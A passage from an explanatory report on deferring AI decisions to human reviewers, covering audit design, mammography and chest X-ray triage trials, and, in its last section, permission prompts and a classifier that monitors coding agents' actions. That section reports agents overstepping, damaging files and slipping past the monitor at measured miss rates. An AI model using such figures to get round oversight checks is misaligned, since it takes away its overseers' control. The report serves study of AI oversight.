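|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 100 | 88% |
| 2 | 22% | 200 | 78% |
| 3 | 22% | 300 | 70% |
| 4 | 17% | 400 | 64% |
| 5 | 10% | 500 | 58% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 600 or more | 54% or less |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their example, 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies. Finding disease in one fewer of them could raise the scan's estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which only 10% had the definitive test. After the standard correction, such a study was about as precise as a study of 100 patients who all had the test.

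Repeating the audit makes the estimate of the capture rate more precise. Twelve monthly audits of 900 cases would contain about 36 errors, enough to put the rate between roughly 64% and 78%, provided the AI and the cases stayed the same all year.

A single audit can detect a large rise in the error rate but will usually miss a small one. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds seven or more errors. About 3% of audits would reach that threshold by chance even if the error rate on kept cases had not changed. If the rate tripled to 1%, one audit would trigger an investigation 79% of the time. If it rose by half, to 0.5%, one audit would do so only 17% of the time.

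An audit itself corrects very few errors. If the AI made 300 errors in the cases it kept and reviewers find three, the other 297 remain. The benefit comes from what the organisation does next, such as deferring more cases or searching for others like the ones the AI got wrong.

### Hiding the audit in the queue

If reviewers check the 900 cases as a separate batch, only one case in 300 will contain an error, compared with one in 100 under full review. The prevalence effect should therefore make them even more likely to miss errors. If they catch only half, the audit will find 1.5 errors on average and none 22% of the time. Finding no errors in 900 cases is then no stronger evidence than finding none in 450 cases checked perfectly.

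Mixing the audited cases into the deferred queue, without marking them, largely avoids this. The queue grows by 9%, from 10,000 cases to 10,900, and the share containing an AI error falls only from 7% to 6.4% (703 cases). Reviewers also see some ordinary cases.

This works only if reviewers can't tell the routine checks from the deferred cases. The screen has to hide the AI's confidence for every case, and preferably its answer too. Reviewers should know that the queue contains some routine checks, because it would be false to tell them that the AI deferred every case. They may still recognise the easiest checks and pay less attention to them, although no radiologist in the clinic study by Evans and colleagues reported that the added mammograms seemed out of place.

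Reviewers will also disagree with the AI when it is right. If they wrongly reverse 2% of its correct answers, they will flag about 18 of the 897 correct cases in the audit along with the three real errors. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would put the error rate at 2.3%, seven times the true figure. A second expert should therefore settle each disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. This takes little extra work because there are only about 21 such cases.

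### Planted cases

A second expert can't help with an error that the first reviewer didn't notice. To estimate how often that happens, an organisation can plant cases whose answers it knows. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's luggage. The system records whether the security officer detects the threat.

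Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that planting images of threats in X-ray scans makes threats more common and gives officers regular feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. It also measures the *hit rate*, the share of planted threats that each officer detects. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

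The hit rate is useful only if the planted images resemble real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of them. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the projected object didn't fit properly into the image or because no attacker would put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

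Officers at this airport detected 88% of planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how well officers detect real ones, because unrealistic images are generally easier to detect. Officers might also learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons. The hit rate still seems good enough for comparing officers, since those who detect more planted threats also do better on a certification test.

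Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors can be used to correct an audit's estimate of how many errors the AI makes. If reviewers catch 80% of planted AI errors and find three errors among 900 audited cases, the audit probably contained 3.75 errors (3 ÷ 0.8), which suggests 375 errors in all 90,000 kept cases. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the true catch rate is lower than 80% and the estimate is still too low.

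The most realistic cases to plant would be ones from earlier audits that the AI got wrong with high confidence. Reviewers find about three per audit, so collecting enough would take a long time, and the collection would leave out the errors they missed, which are probably the hardest to spot. In medicine, someone must also make sure that a planted scan never leads to treatment for a real patient.

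### Which kept cases to check

In a purely random audit, reviewers mostly check cases that the AI almost certainly got right. *Risk-weighted sampling* selects more of the cases where an error is likely or would do serious harm. *Disagreement-based sampling* runs a second model on the same cases and sends reviewers the ones where the two models disagree.

Suppose 200 of the 300 confident errors are in the 10,000 kept cases with the lowest confidence, and the other 100 are spread among the remaining 80,000. A second model disagrees with the AI on 1,800 kept cases, including 180 of the errors. (These numbers are also invented.)

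| Choice of 900 kept cases | Errors in the sample, on average | Errors with no chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted: 450 from the lowest-confidence 10,000, 450 from the rest | about 10 | 0 |
| Disagreement-based | 90 | 120 |

The risk-weighted sample contains three times as many errors as the random one, but it gives only a slightly better estimate of the total. Each error found among the lowest-confidence cases counts as about 22 in the estimate, and each error found among the rest counts as about 178. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the 450 cases sampled from the rest include an error. Its standard deviation is about 149 errors, compared with 173 for the random sample.

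Disagreement-based sampling is by far the best way to find errors in this example. One in ten of the cases it selects contains an error, so reviewers are unlikely to experience underload. But it can't find the 120 errors that both models make, or show how many there are. An organisation that uses it also needs a random sample to estimate the error rate.

Disagreement can also give early warning that a change in the data has made a model worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, with a method that rarely raises an alarm over harmless changes. They tested the method on standard datasets and hospital records. A hospital could use such warnings to decide when to do a larger audit.

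A system can also use audits to adjust its deferral rule automatically. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), the system sends people every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of the cases above it. The user chooses the share of the AI's errors that may go unreviewed. An error in a case below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly, while an error found in a random check raises it by much more, because it represents many errors that nobody saw. If people check 1% of the cases above the threshold, each error they find counts as 100.

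This keeps the share of errors that go unreviewed close to the target, even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated or the cases change. It can also greatly reduce the number of cases people review. They would have to review 70% of all cases to let no more than 30% of errors through by random checks alone. In the worked example, deferral by confidence meets the same limit with people reviewing 10%.

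The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare, though. The gap between the actual share and the target can be as large as

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ number of AI errors

where γ is the share of cases above the threshold that people check and η controls how far the threshold moves after each error. With 1,000 errors and a 1% check, the second term alone allows a gap of 10 percentage points. In the tests on chatbot safety by Gibbs and colleagues, between 21% and 30% of cases counted as errors, so the system had far more to learn from than it would in the worked example. The method also assumes that human checks are always right. If a reviewer overlooks an error in a random check, the system treats the AI's answer as correct and leaves the threshold too low.

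## Trials of selective deferral against review of every case

An organisation can audit its deferral rule to count the errors it lets through, but finding out whether full review would have left fewer requires running both arrangements on similar cases. The cleanest comparison so far is a fact-checking experiment with members of the public. The breast screening trials are much larger and involve real patients, but each changed several things at once.

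### Five ways to check a statement

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and were told the correct answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without web access. The researchers converted its raw scores into calibrated probabilities. On its own, the AI would have judged 73.3% of the statements correctly.

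In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's assessment. Call this assessment x, the probability that the statement is true. An AI that decides alone should answer "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the chance that a person gets the statement right after seeing x. The AI should therefore keep a statement when

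the larger of x and 1 − x > V(x)

This is the learning-to-defer rule with no penalty for using human time, except that V(x) describes a person who has seen the AI's answer, while h usually describes one who hasn't.

When the AI's assessment was 0.5, it could only guess, but people were right 62% of the time. When its assessment was 0.81, the AI was right 81% of the time and people about 79%. The best rule deferred statements with assessments from 0.33 to 0.69 to people and let the AI decide the rest.

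V(x) fell below the AI's own accuracy mainly because participants were overconfident in what they found out for themselves. They could have matched the AI by copying its answers. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was sure (x = 1) than when x was 0.5, but this had only a small effect on accuracy.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs. The last column, calculated from the paper's estimates, gives the average time per statement. Statements the AI did not pass to a person count as zero seconds.

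| Design | Answers right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI keeps confident cases and hides its assessment of the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI keeps confident cases and shows its assessment of the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

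The best deferral design scored 2.6 percentage points higher than full review with the exact assessment and took less than half the human time. In this stage, full review did slightly worse than the AI alone, so people overturned more right answers than wrong ones. In the first stage, full review and the AI alone performed about equally well.

Showing people the AI's uncertain assessments raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was small because V(x), people's accuracy when shown an assessment of x, is almost flat between the two thresholds, so they do about as well whether they see 0.45 or 0.6. When the system hid its individual assessments, people learned only that 57% of the deferred statements were true. If V(x) were linear in that range, average accuracy would equal V at the average assessment, and the individual figures would add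 nothing.

Combining the AI's assessment with each person's own rating would have improved little on simple deferral. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical model that combined the two in the best possible way would have reached 75.3%.

The method assumes that V(x) stays the same whatever the deferral rule. This is similar to assuming that a reviewer never changes, but the researchers tested it by running the designs. From the first stage, they predicted 75.1% and 74.8% for the two deferral designs, very close to the actual results. They underestimated how well people would do without AI by 1.6 points, probably because the statements the AI is sure about are also easier for people.

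This is good evidence that deferral can beat full review, but not that it fixes underload. The AI was wrong about more than a quarter of the statements, so reviewers had plenty of errors to find. They also saw only eight statements under each design, too few for them to become bored or get used to a new mix. Deferral did better because it stopped people from overruling the AI where the AI was more accurate.

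### Simulations with recorded readings

In breast screening, AI errors and cancers are both much rarer. Before any clinic tried deferral there, researchers simulated it using old mammograms and radiologists' original decisions.

The German simulation by Leibig and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the thresholds. The table compares three of the threshold settings with a single radiologist at the two new screening sites. The middle row is the setting used for the results given earlier.

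| Examinations correctly cleared by the software | Change in cancers detected | Change in healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 73.8% | −0.4 points | +2.5 points |
| 63.0% | +2.6 points | +1.0 point |
| 44.5% | +6.1 points | −2.4 points |

The small loss in the first row could be due to chance. A programme would choose an option near the top of the table if its main aim is to save work, or near the bottom if its main aim is to find cancer.

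Screening had found every cancer in these data, so the simulation couldn't count cancers that the software and both original readers would miss. It also treated the software's confident answers as final, including its false alarms.

Leibig and colleagues report that the examinations left for the radiologist contained about the same share of cancers as the whole caseload, because the software had removed obvious cancers as well as obviously healthy breasts. Any improvement in detection from this kind of two-sided deferral would therefore have to come from something other than the prevalence effect.

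In *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google (2023) tested a learned deferral rule on several collections of scans. They trained the rule separately from the AI that reads the scans. It needs only the AI's predictions, the clinicians' diagnoses and the correct answers for a set of past cases.

On data from the UK, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, the system found as many cancers as they did. It raised 25% fewer false alarms and cut clinicians' image reading by 66%. In a large US dataset, it again matched clinicians' detection, while false alarms fell by 32% and clinicians' workload by 55%. For lung cancer on CT scans, false alarms fell by 11% and workload by 93%. The deferral rule also adapted to a new population, where the AI alone did much worse, after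 training on only 40 of its cases.

The results for ranking cases are impressive, but both simulations assume that the new queue wouldn't change how clinicians read. That assumption matters most for lung cancer, where doctors would see only about 7% of the scans they used to see.

### German clinics that still read every mammogram

The PRAIM study evaluated a later version of the German software at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

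Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, as German rules require, and discussed her case with a senior colleague if either found something suspicious. The software marked 56.7% of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the software judged one of those normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area highlighted. The software did not label the rest.

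Radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations marked normal, 30 seconds for those with no mark and 99 seconds for those rated highly suspicious. Although radiologists look at every image, this kind of full review partly resembles deferral because they spend much less time on the examinations marked normal.

The radiologists may have missed cancers in those 16 seconds. Among the examinations marked normal, radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers in 154,891, or about one in 7,700. When neither radiologist used it, they found 25 in 107,164, or about one in 4,300. At the second rate, radiologists using the software would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

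Radiologists sent marked examinations to a discussion about as often with the software (5.2%) as without it (5.1%), and they recalled similar shares of the women (1.2% and 1.1%). If the mark had made them careless, they should have referred fewer of these women for a second look. Fewer of the recalled women had a biopsy when radiologists used the software, though, so the radiologists may have been recalling the wrong women. With only 45 cancers in all, chance may also account for part of the gap.

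The two groups of women may also have differed, because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software. Some used the new viewer to read all the examinations marked normal, then switched to their old one for the rest. The old viewer let them enlarge all four images at once, and shared annotations worked better when colleagues used the same program. As a result, the group without AI contained more women who were likely to have cancer.

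Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the team of radiologists and whether the software had marked the images as normal. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without. After it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, which made detection 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with the software (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without), but that difference could be due to chance.

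The correction more than doubled the apparent benefit, so the result depends heavily on it. Reassuringly, a check in which the AI should have made no difference found almost no difference. But the correction can't remove bias from unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist glimpsing an odd shadow in a "normal" examination and opening it in the old viewer.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the warnings. They led radiologists to reconsider 1,077 examinations and diagnose 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the whole difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups. In these cases the software was checking the radiologist's reading, which a system can do whether or not it decides other cases without a radiologist.

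### What if nobody had read the normal ones?

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every examination it marked as normal. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679, that radiologists found in those examinations. After the same correction, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

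This would have removed 56.7% of the examinations from the radiologists' list, but a smaller share of their reading time. In the AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination marked normal and 67 seconds on any other. Examinations marked normal made up 59.4% of that group, so they took about 46% of the reading time. The saving might be larger in a clinic that doesn't already use the marks to speed up its reading.

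Like the simulations, the calculation assumes that a shorter list wouldn't change how radiologists read. It also counts only detected cancers. Any tumour that the software marked as normal and two radiologists then missed would be found only later, and the researchers planned to look for such cancers two to three years after screening.

### A Spanish trial without human reading

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested the step that PRAIM only modelled. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, describes 31,301 women whose images were all assessed in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, software classified low-risk examinations as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

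According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and cleared those scoring 1 to 7 without a radiologist reading them. It cleared 19,917 examinations and left 11,384 for the radiologists, which reduced their workload by 63.6%.

The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the standard strategy, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But it recalled 14.8% more women. The trial's designers had decided in advance to call the AI strategy *non-inferior*, meaning not unacceptably worse, only if they could rule out an increase of more than 5% in recalls, which they could not.

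Because both strategies covered the same women, it is possible to work out where the cancers were.

| | In the 19,917 unread examinations | In the 11,384 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the standard strategy | 11 | 187 | 198 |
| Found by the AI strategy | 0 | 228 | 228 |
| Found by either | 11 | 241 | 252 |

So the unread group contained at least 11 cancers, or about one in 1,800 examinations. Most were subtle, and nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammogram that builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles.

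Those 11 make up 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found. In the Norwegian data from *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, clearing exams with scores of 1 to 7 would have missed only 3.1%. The Spanish figure is based on so few cancers that the true rates could be the same, but it gives no reason to expect better results in practice than in simulation.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares these 11 missed cancers with 54 that the standard strategy missed. That comparison is too favourable to the AI strategy because it omits 13 cancers that radiologists failed to act on in examinations they did read. The fair comparison is between the 24 cancers that only the AI strategy missed and the 54, which still clearly favours the AI strategy. The company adds that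 the software's American clearance and European certificate do not yet cover its use without human reading.

The 11 cancers are a minimum, because they include only those that radiologists noticed in standard reading, and both strategies probably missed some tumours. Researchers would normally count the interval cancers that appear over the next two years, but that wouldn't help to compare the strategies here. Doctors followed up the findings of both strategies, so any cancer that appeared later was one that both had missed.

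### Why recalls went up

Based on the published percentages, the AI strategy recalled about 1,720 women and the standard strategy about 1,500. With these 220 extra recalls, the AI strategy detected a net 30 more cancers. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 13.2% in both strategies, so the extra recalls were no less likely to find cancer than the usual ones, but about 190 more women without cancer had further tests.

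Radiologists must have increased recalls among the women whose images they still read by more than 14.8%, because the increase more than made up for the recalls lost in the unread group. Under the AI strategy, no woman in that group could be recalled, whereas the standard readers had recalled at least the 11 who turned out to have cancer, and surely some healthy women too.

This fits Al-Bazzaz's study, in which radiologists recalled more women when they read a list with a high proportion of cancers. In Córdoba, cancers made up about 2.1% of the radiologists' queue, compared with 0.8% of all examinations, a much smaller increase than in that study. The AI's support is another possible cause, since it may lead radiologists to recall a woman for something they would otherwise have ignored.

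The results for the two kinds of image suggest that the mix of cases in the queue doesn't fully explain the rise in recalls. The queue shrank by about the same amount for both, 62.1% for ordinary digital mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis. But recalls and detection rose for digital mammograms and stayed stable for tomosynthesis. If a shorter queue with a higher proportion of cancers were enough to make radiologists recall more women, recalls should have risen for both.

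### A Swedish trial with one reader instead of none

The MASAI trial in Sweden has the best measure of the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every examination in the group without AI, while in the AI group one radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones.

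The researchers then counted interval cancers for two years and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. There were 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the trial allowed an increase of up to 20%, this showed non-inferiority, but not that AI reduced interval cancers.

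Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 compared with 89), and fewer were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 compared with 48).

So detection can improve without more false alarms, even when radiologists do less work on low-risk images. But one radiologist still read each of those images, and a second reader adds less than the first, who has already found the more obvious cancers. The trial therefore can't show how many more interval cancers there would have been if no radiologist had read the low-risk images.

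### The missing comparison

The three studies differ most in what happened to the examinations that the software rated as low risk.

| Study | Readers for low-risk examinations | Readers for the rest | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two | Two, with AI warnings | Two readers without AI |
| AITIC | None | Two, with AI support | Two readers without AI |
| MASAI | One | Two, with AI support | Two readers without AI |

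In all three trials, the software also drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas, which the comparison group had to find unaided. Their results therefore combine the effect of deferral with the effect of that help.

In the Spanish study, radiologists read some examinations under both strategies. They found 187 (78%) of the 241 known cancers in these examinations without AI and 228 (95%) with AI support. This improvement accounts for the AI strategy's whole advantage, since leaving the other examinations unread reduced the number of cancers it found by 11.

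The break-even condition leads to the same conclusion when applied to cancers instead of AI errors. The rule sent 96% of the known cancers to radiologists, who found 95% of those, so the AI strategy found 90% overall, compared with 79% for standard reading. But if two radiologists had read every examination with AI support, and had done as well on the 11,384 examinations as they actually did, they would have needed to find only one of the 11 cancers in the unread group to beat the AI strategy. Finding all 11 would have brought them to 95%.

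A trial of deferral needs to test whether the radiologists would have done as well if they had read every image. Part of the rise from 78% to 95% may have come from reading fewer images, a larger share of which showed cancer, as the argument for deferral predicts. Or the whole rise may have come from the AI's support, in which case the same radiologists would have found more cancers by reading everything. A trial could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same AI support and leaving the low-risk images unread in only one of them.

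Even that trial would test only one kind of deferral. All three studies used risk triage, so they provide little evidence about a queue containing only the cases the AI is uncertain about.

The Spanish result still matters to a screening programme in which two radiologists now read every image without AI. Such a programme could adopt AI support and selective deferral together, and on the evidence so far it would find more cancers with about a third of the reading, but with more recalls. If a programme's radiologists already have AI support, these trials show only that leaving images unread would save time.

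### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Software has also started to clear chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Oxipit received the first European certificate for this use. Chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, so the possible savings are large.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which software sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal. Across these studies, the software cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of the X-rays. The table shows five of the studies, and its last two columns are calculated from the review's counts.

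| Location | X-rays | Cleared by the software | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | Share of abnormal X-rays that the software cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 4% |
| India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |
| Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 2.0% | 8% |
| Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2% |

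In each of the three largest studies, about one in 1,000 of the X-rays the software cleared was abnormal. In one of them, the Indian study, the software still cleared a third of all the abnormal X-rays, and its error rate among cleared X-rays was low only because very few people in the study had anything wrong with them. The software in Singapore passed nearly all the abnormal X-rays to a person, but its error rate among cleared X-rays was much higher because abnormal X-rays were so common at that hospital.

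The Moscow study is the only large one in which software sorted X-rays as they arrived in ordinary practice. The software cut costs by 43.7% over five months, but its reported accuracy looks too good. The review lists 260,058 abnormal X-rays that the software passed on, and no normal ones. That would mean 45% of people at routine check-ups had an abnormal X-ray, whereas the usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%. The study may have counted every X-ray the software passed on as abnormal, in which case the counts don't show how well the software recognises disease.

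Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies followed new patients, and five had a high risk of bias. The review's lead author also led the Moscow study. Like the breast screening simulations, the studies mainly measured which X-rays the software would clear. The review contains no figures on whether radiologists became more accurate on the X-rays that remained.

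Full review isn't a very high standard to beat here. In a Danish study covered by the review, radiologists' reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, whereas the software passed on 99.1% of them. But the software was extremely cautious and cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays. Radiologists would still have to read the X-rays it passed on and might miss disease in them, so the combined system could find at most 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays.

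### Whether the software's misses are worse

A system can miss fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists do and still cause more harm, if the ones it misses are more serious. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a second Danish study, led by the radiologist Louis Lind Plesner, set out to test this. The results appear in *AI off label tool can correctly exclude pathology chest radiographs*.

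When the researchers set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did, both missed 12.8%. The misses divided up like this:

| Seriousness of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Clinically significant | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Clinically insignificant | 6.5% | 8.1% |

(The figures are shares of all abnormal X-rays.)

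At equal accuracy, the software missed twice as many critical findings as the reports did. A hospital can compensate by making the software more cautious. When it passed on at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, it missed no more critical findings than the reports did. But more caution also leaves reviewers with more normal X-rays to read. The software cleared 52.7% of normal X-rays when set to pass on 98% of abnormal ones, and only 24.5% when set to pass on 99.9%.

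How many X-rays software can safely clear also depends on what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues point out that some studies count an X-ray as normal only if it shows nothing unusual, while others accept minor changes that need no treatment. An X-ray taken after an operation may look alarming even when it shows what the surgeon expected.

The software may also be right that an X-ray is normal when the patient still needs further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one, but software that analyses only the image can't. They therefore propose letting the doctor who ordered the X-ray ask for a radiologist's opinion after the software has cleared it. Some of the software's confident errors could then still reach a radiologist, provided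 the doctor has a reason to doubt the result.

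## AI agents that ask for approval only sometimes

Screening software makes one decision about each patient, and that decision doesn't affect the next patient. A coding agent takes a long series of actions, such as searching files, editing them and running commands, and each action can affect later ones. *Aegis OS* (2026) examined 52 real coding sessions containing 28,087 actions, or about 540 per session, which is more than most people could review carefully.

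### Habitual approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Users can have a high approval rate without being careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. At some point, 62% of users have switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands.

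In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

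### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, mostly run without a check. A *classifier*, a separate AI model, reviews riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision.

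When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

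Auto mode blocks actions more because they could cause harm than because it is uncertain. Chow's rule, which compares the expected loss from a mistake with the burden of a review, can account for this if the loss varies by action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interruption takes a minute. If the agent is 60% sure about renaming a variable, and the change takes a minute to undo, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes and it shouldn't ask. If it is 99% sure about deleting a database that would take 1,000 minutes to rebuild, the expected loss is ten minutes and it should ask. Auto mode uses written rules about which actions are dangerous and what counts as the user's consent, rather than calculating expected losses.

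The actions that auto mode blocks also count as kept cases, because the user doesn't decide them. In the Spanish screening trial, by contrast, radiologists read every examination the software didn't clear. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes a system closer to the trial's, built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person reviewed anything sensitive. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

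Anthropic's test results suggest why it relies so little on the user. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, would on its own block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage takes a slower look at whatever the filter flags, which cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The rates of wrong blocks come from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but the miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

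If Anthropic had instead sent users everything the quick filter flagged, the capture rate would be about 93%. But users would have to catch 89% of the dangerous actions sent to them to match the 83% that the two stages stop together (0.83 ÷ 0.934). They would also get about 850 needless prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions.

Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar system called Auto-review. Its classifier can open project files before it decides, because the same command may be safe or dangerous depending on what a file contains. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the system lets through.

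Programmers can review the agent's changes to the code afterwards and undo them, a safeguard that a patient cleared by software doesn't have. But this doesn't help if the agent has already leaked a password or deleted data that wasn't backed up.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people answering permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

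The main outcome was the share of dangerous commands blocked, which was 13.6% for the testers and 89% for auto mode. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlap. (The figures of 137 and 110 are calculated from the others.)

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

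Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If they had reviewed every command in addition to the classifier, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Asking users less often might keep them closer to 17%, but at that rate they would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

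Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a clear interest in this result. Before it published the data, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said publicly that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to the developer Simon Willison. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to classify than commands often are. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused in the same sessions.

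The study shows that a classifier can outperform people who click through prompts. It doesn't show how well people would do if they saw only a few well-chosen prompts, because no group worked that way. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

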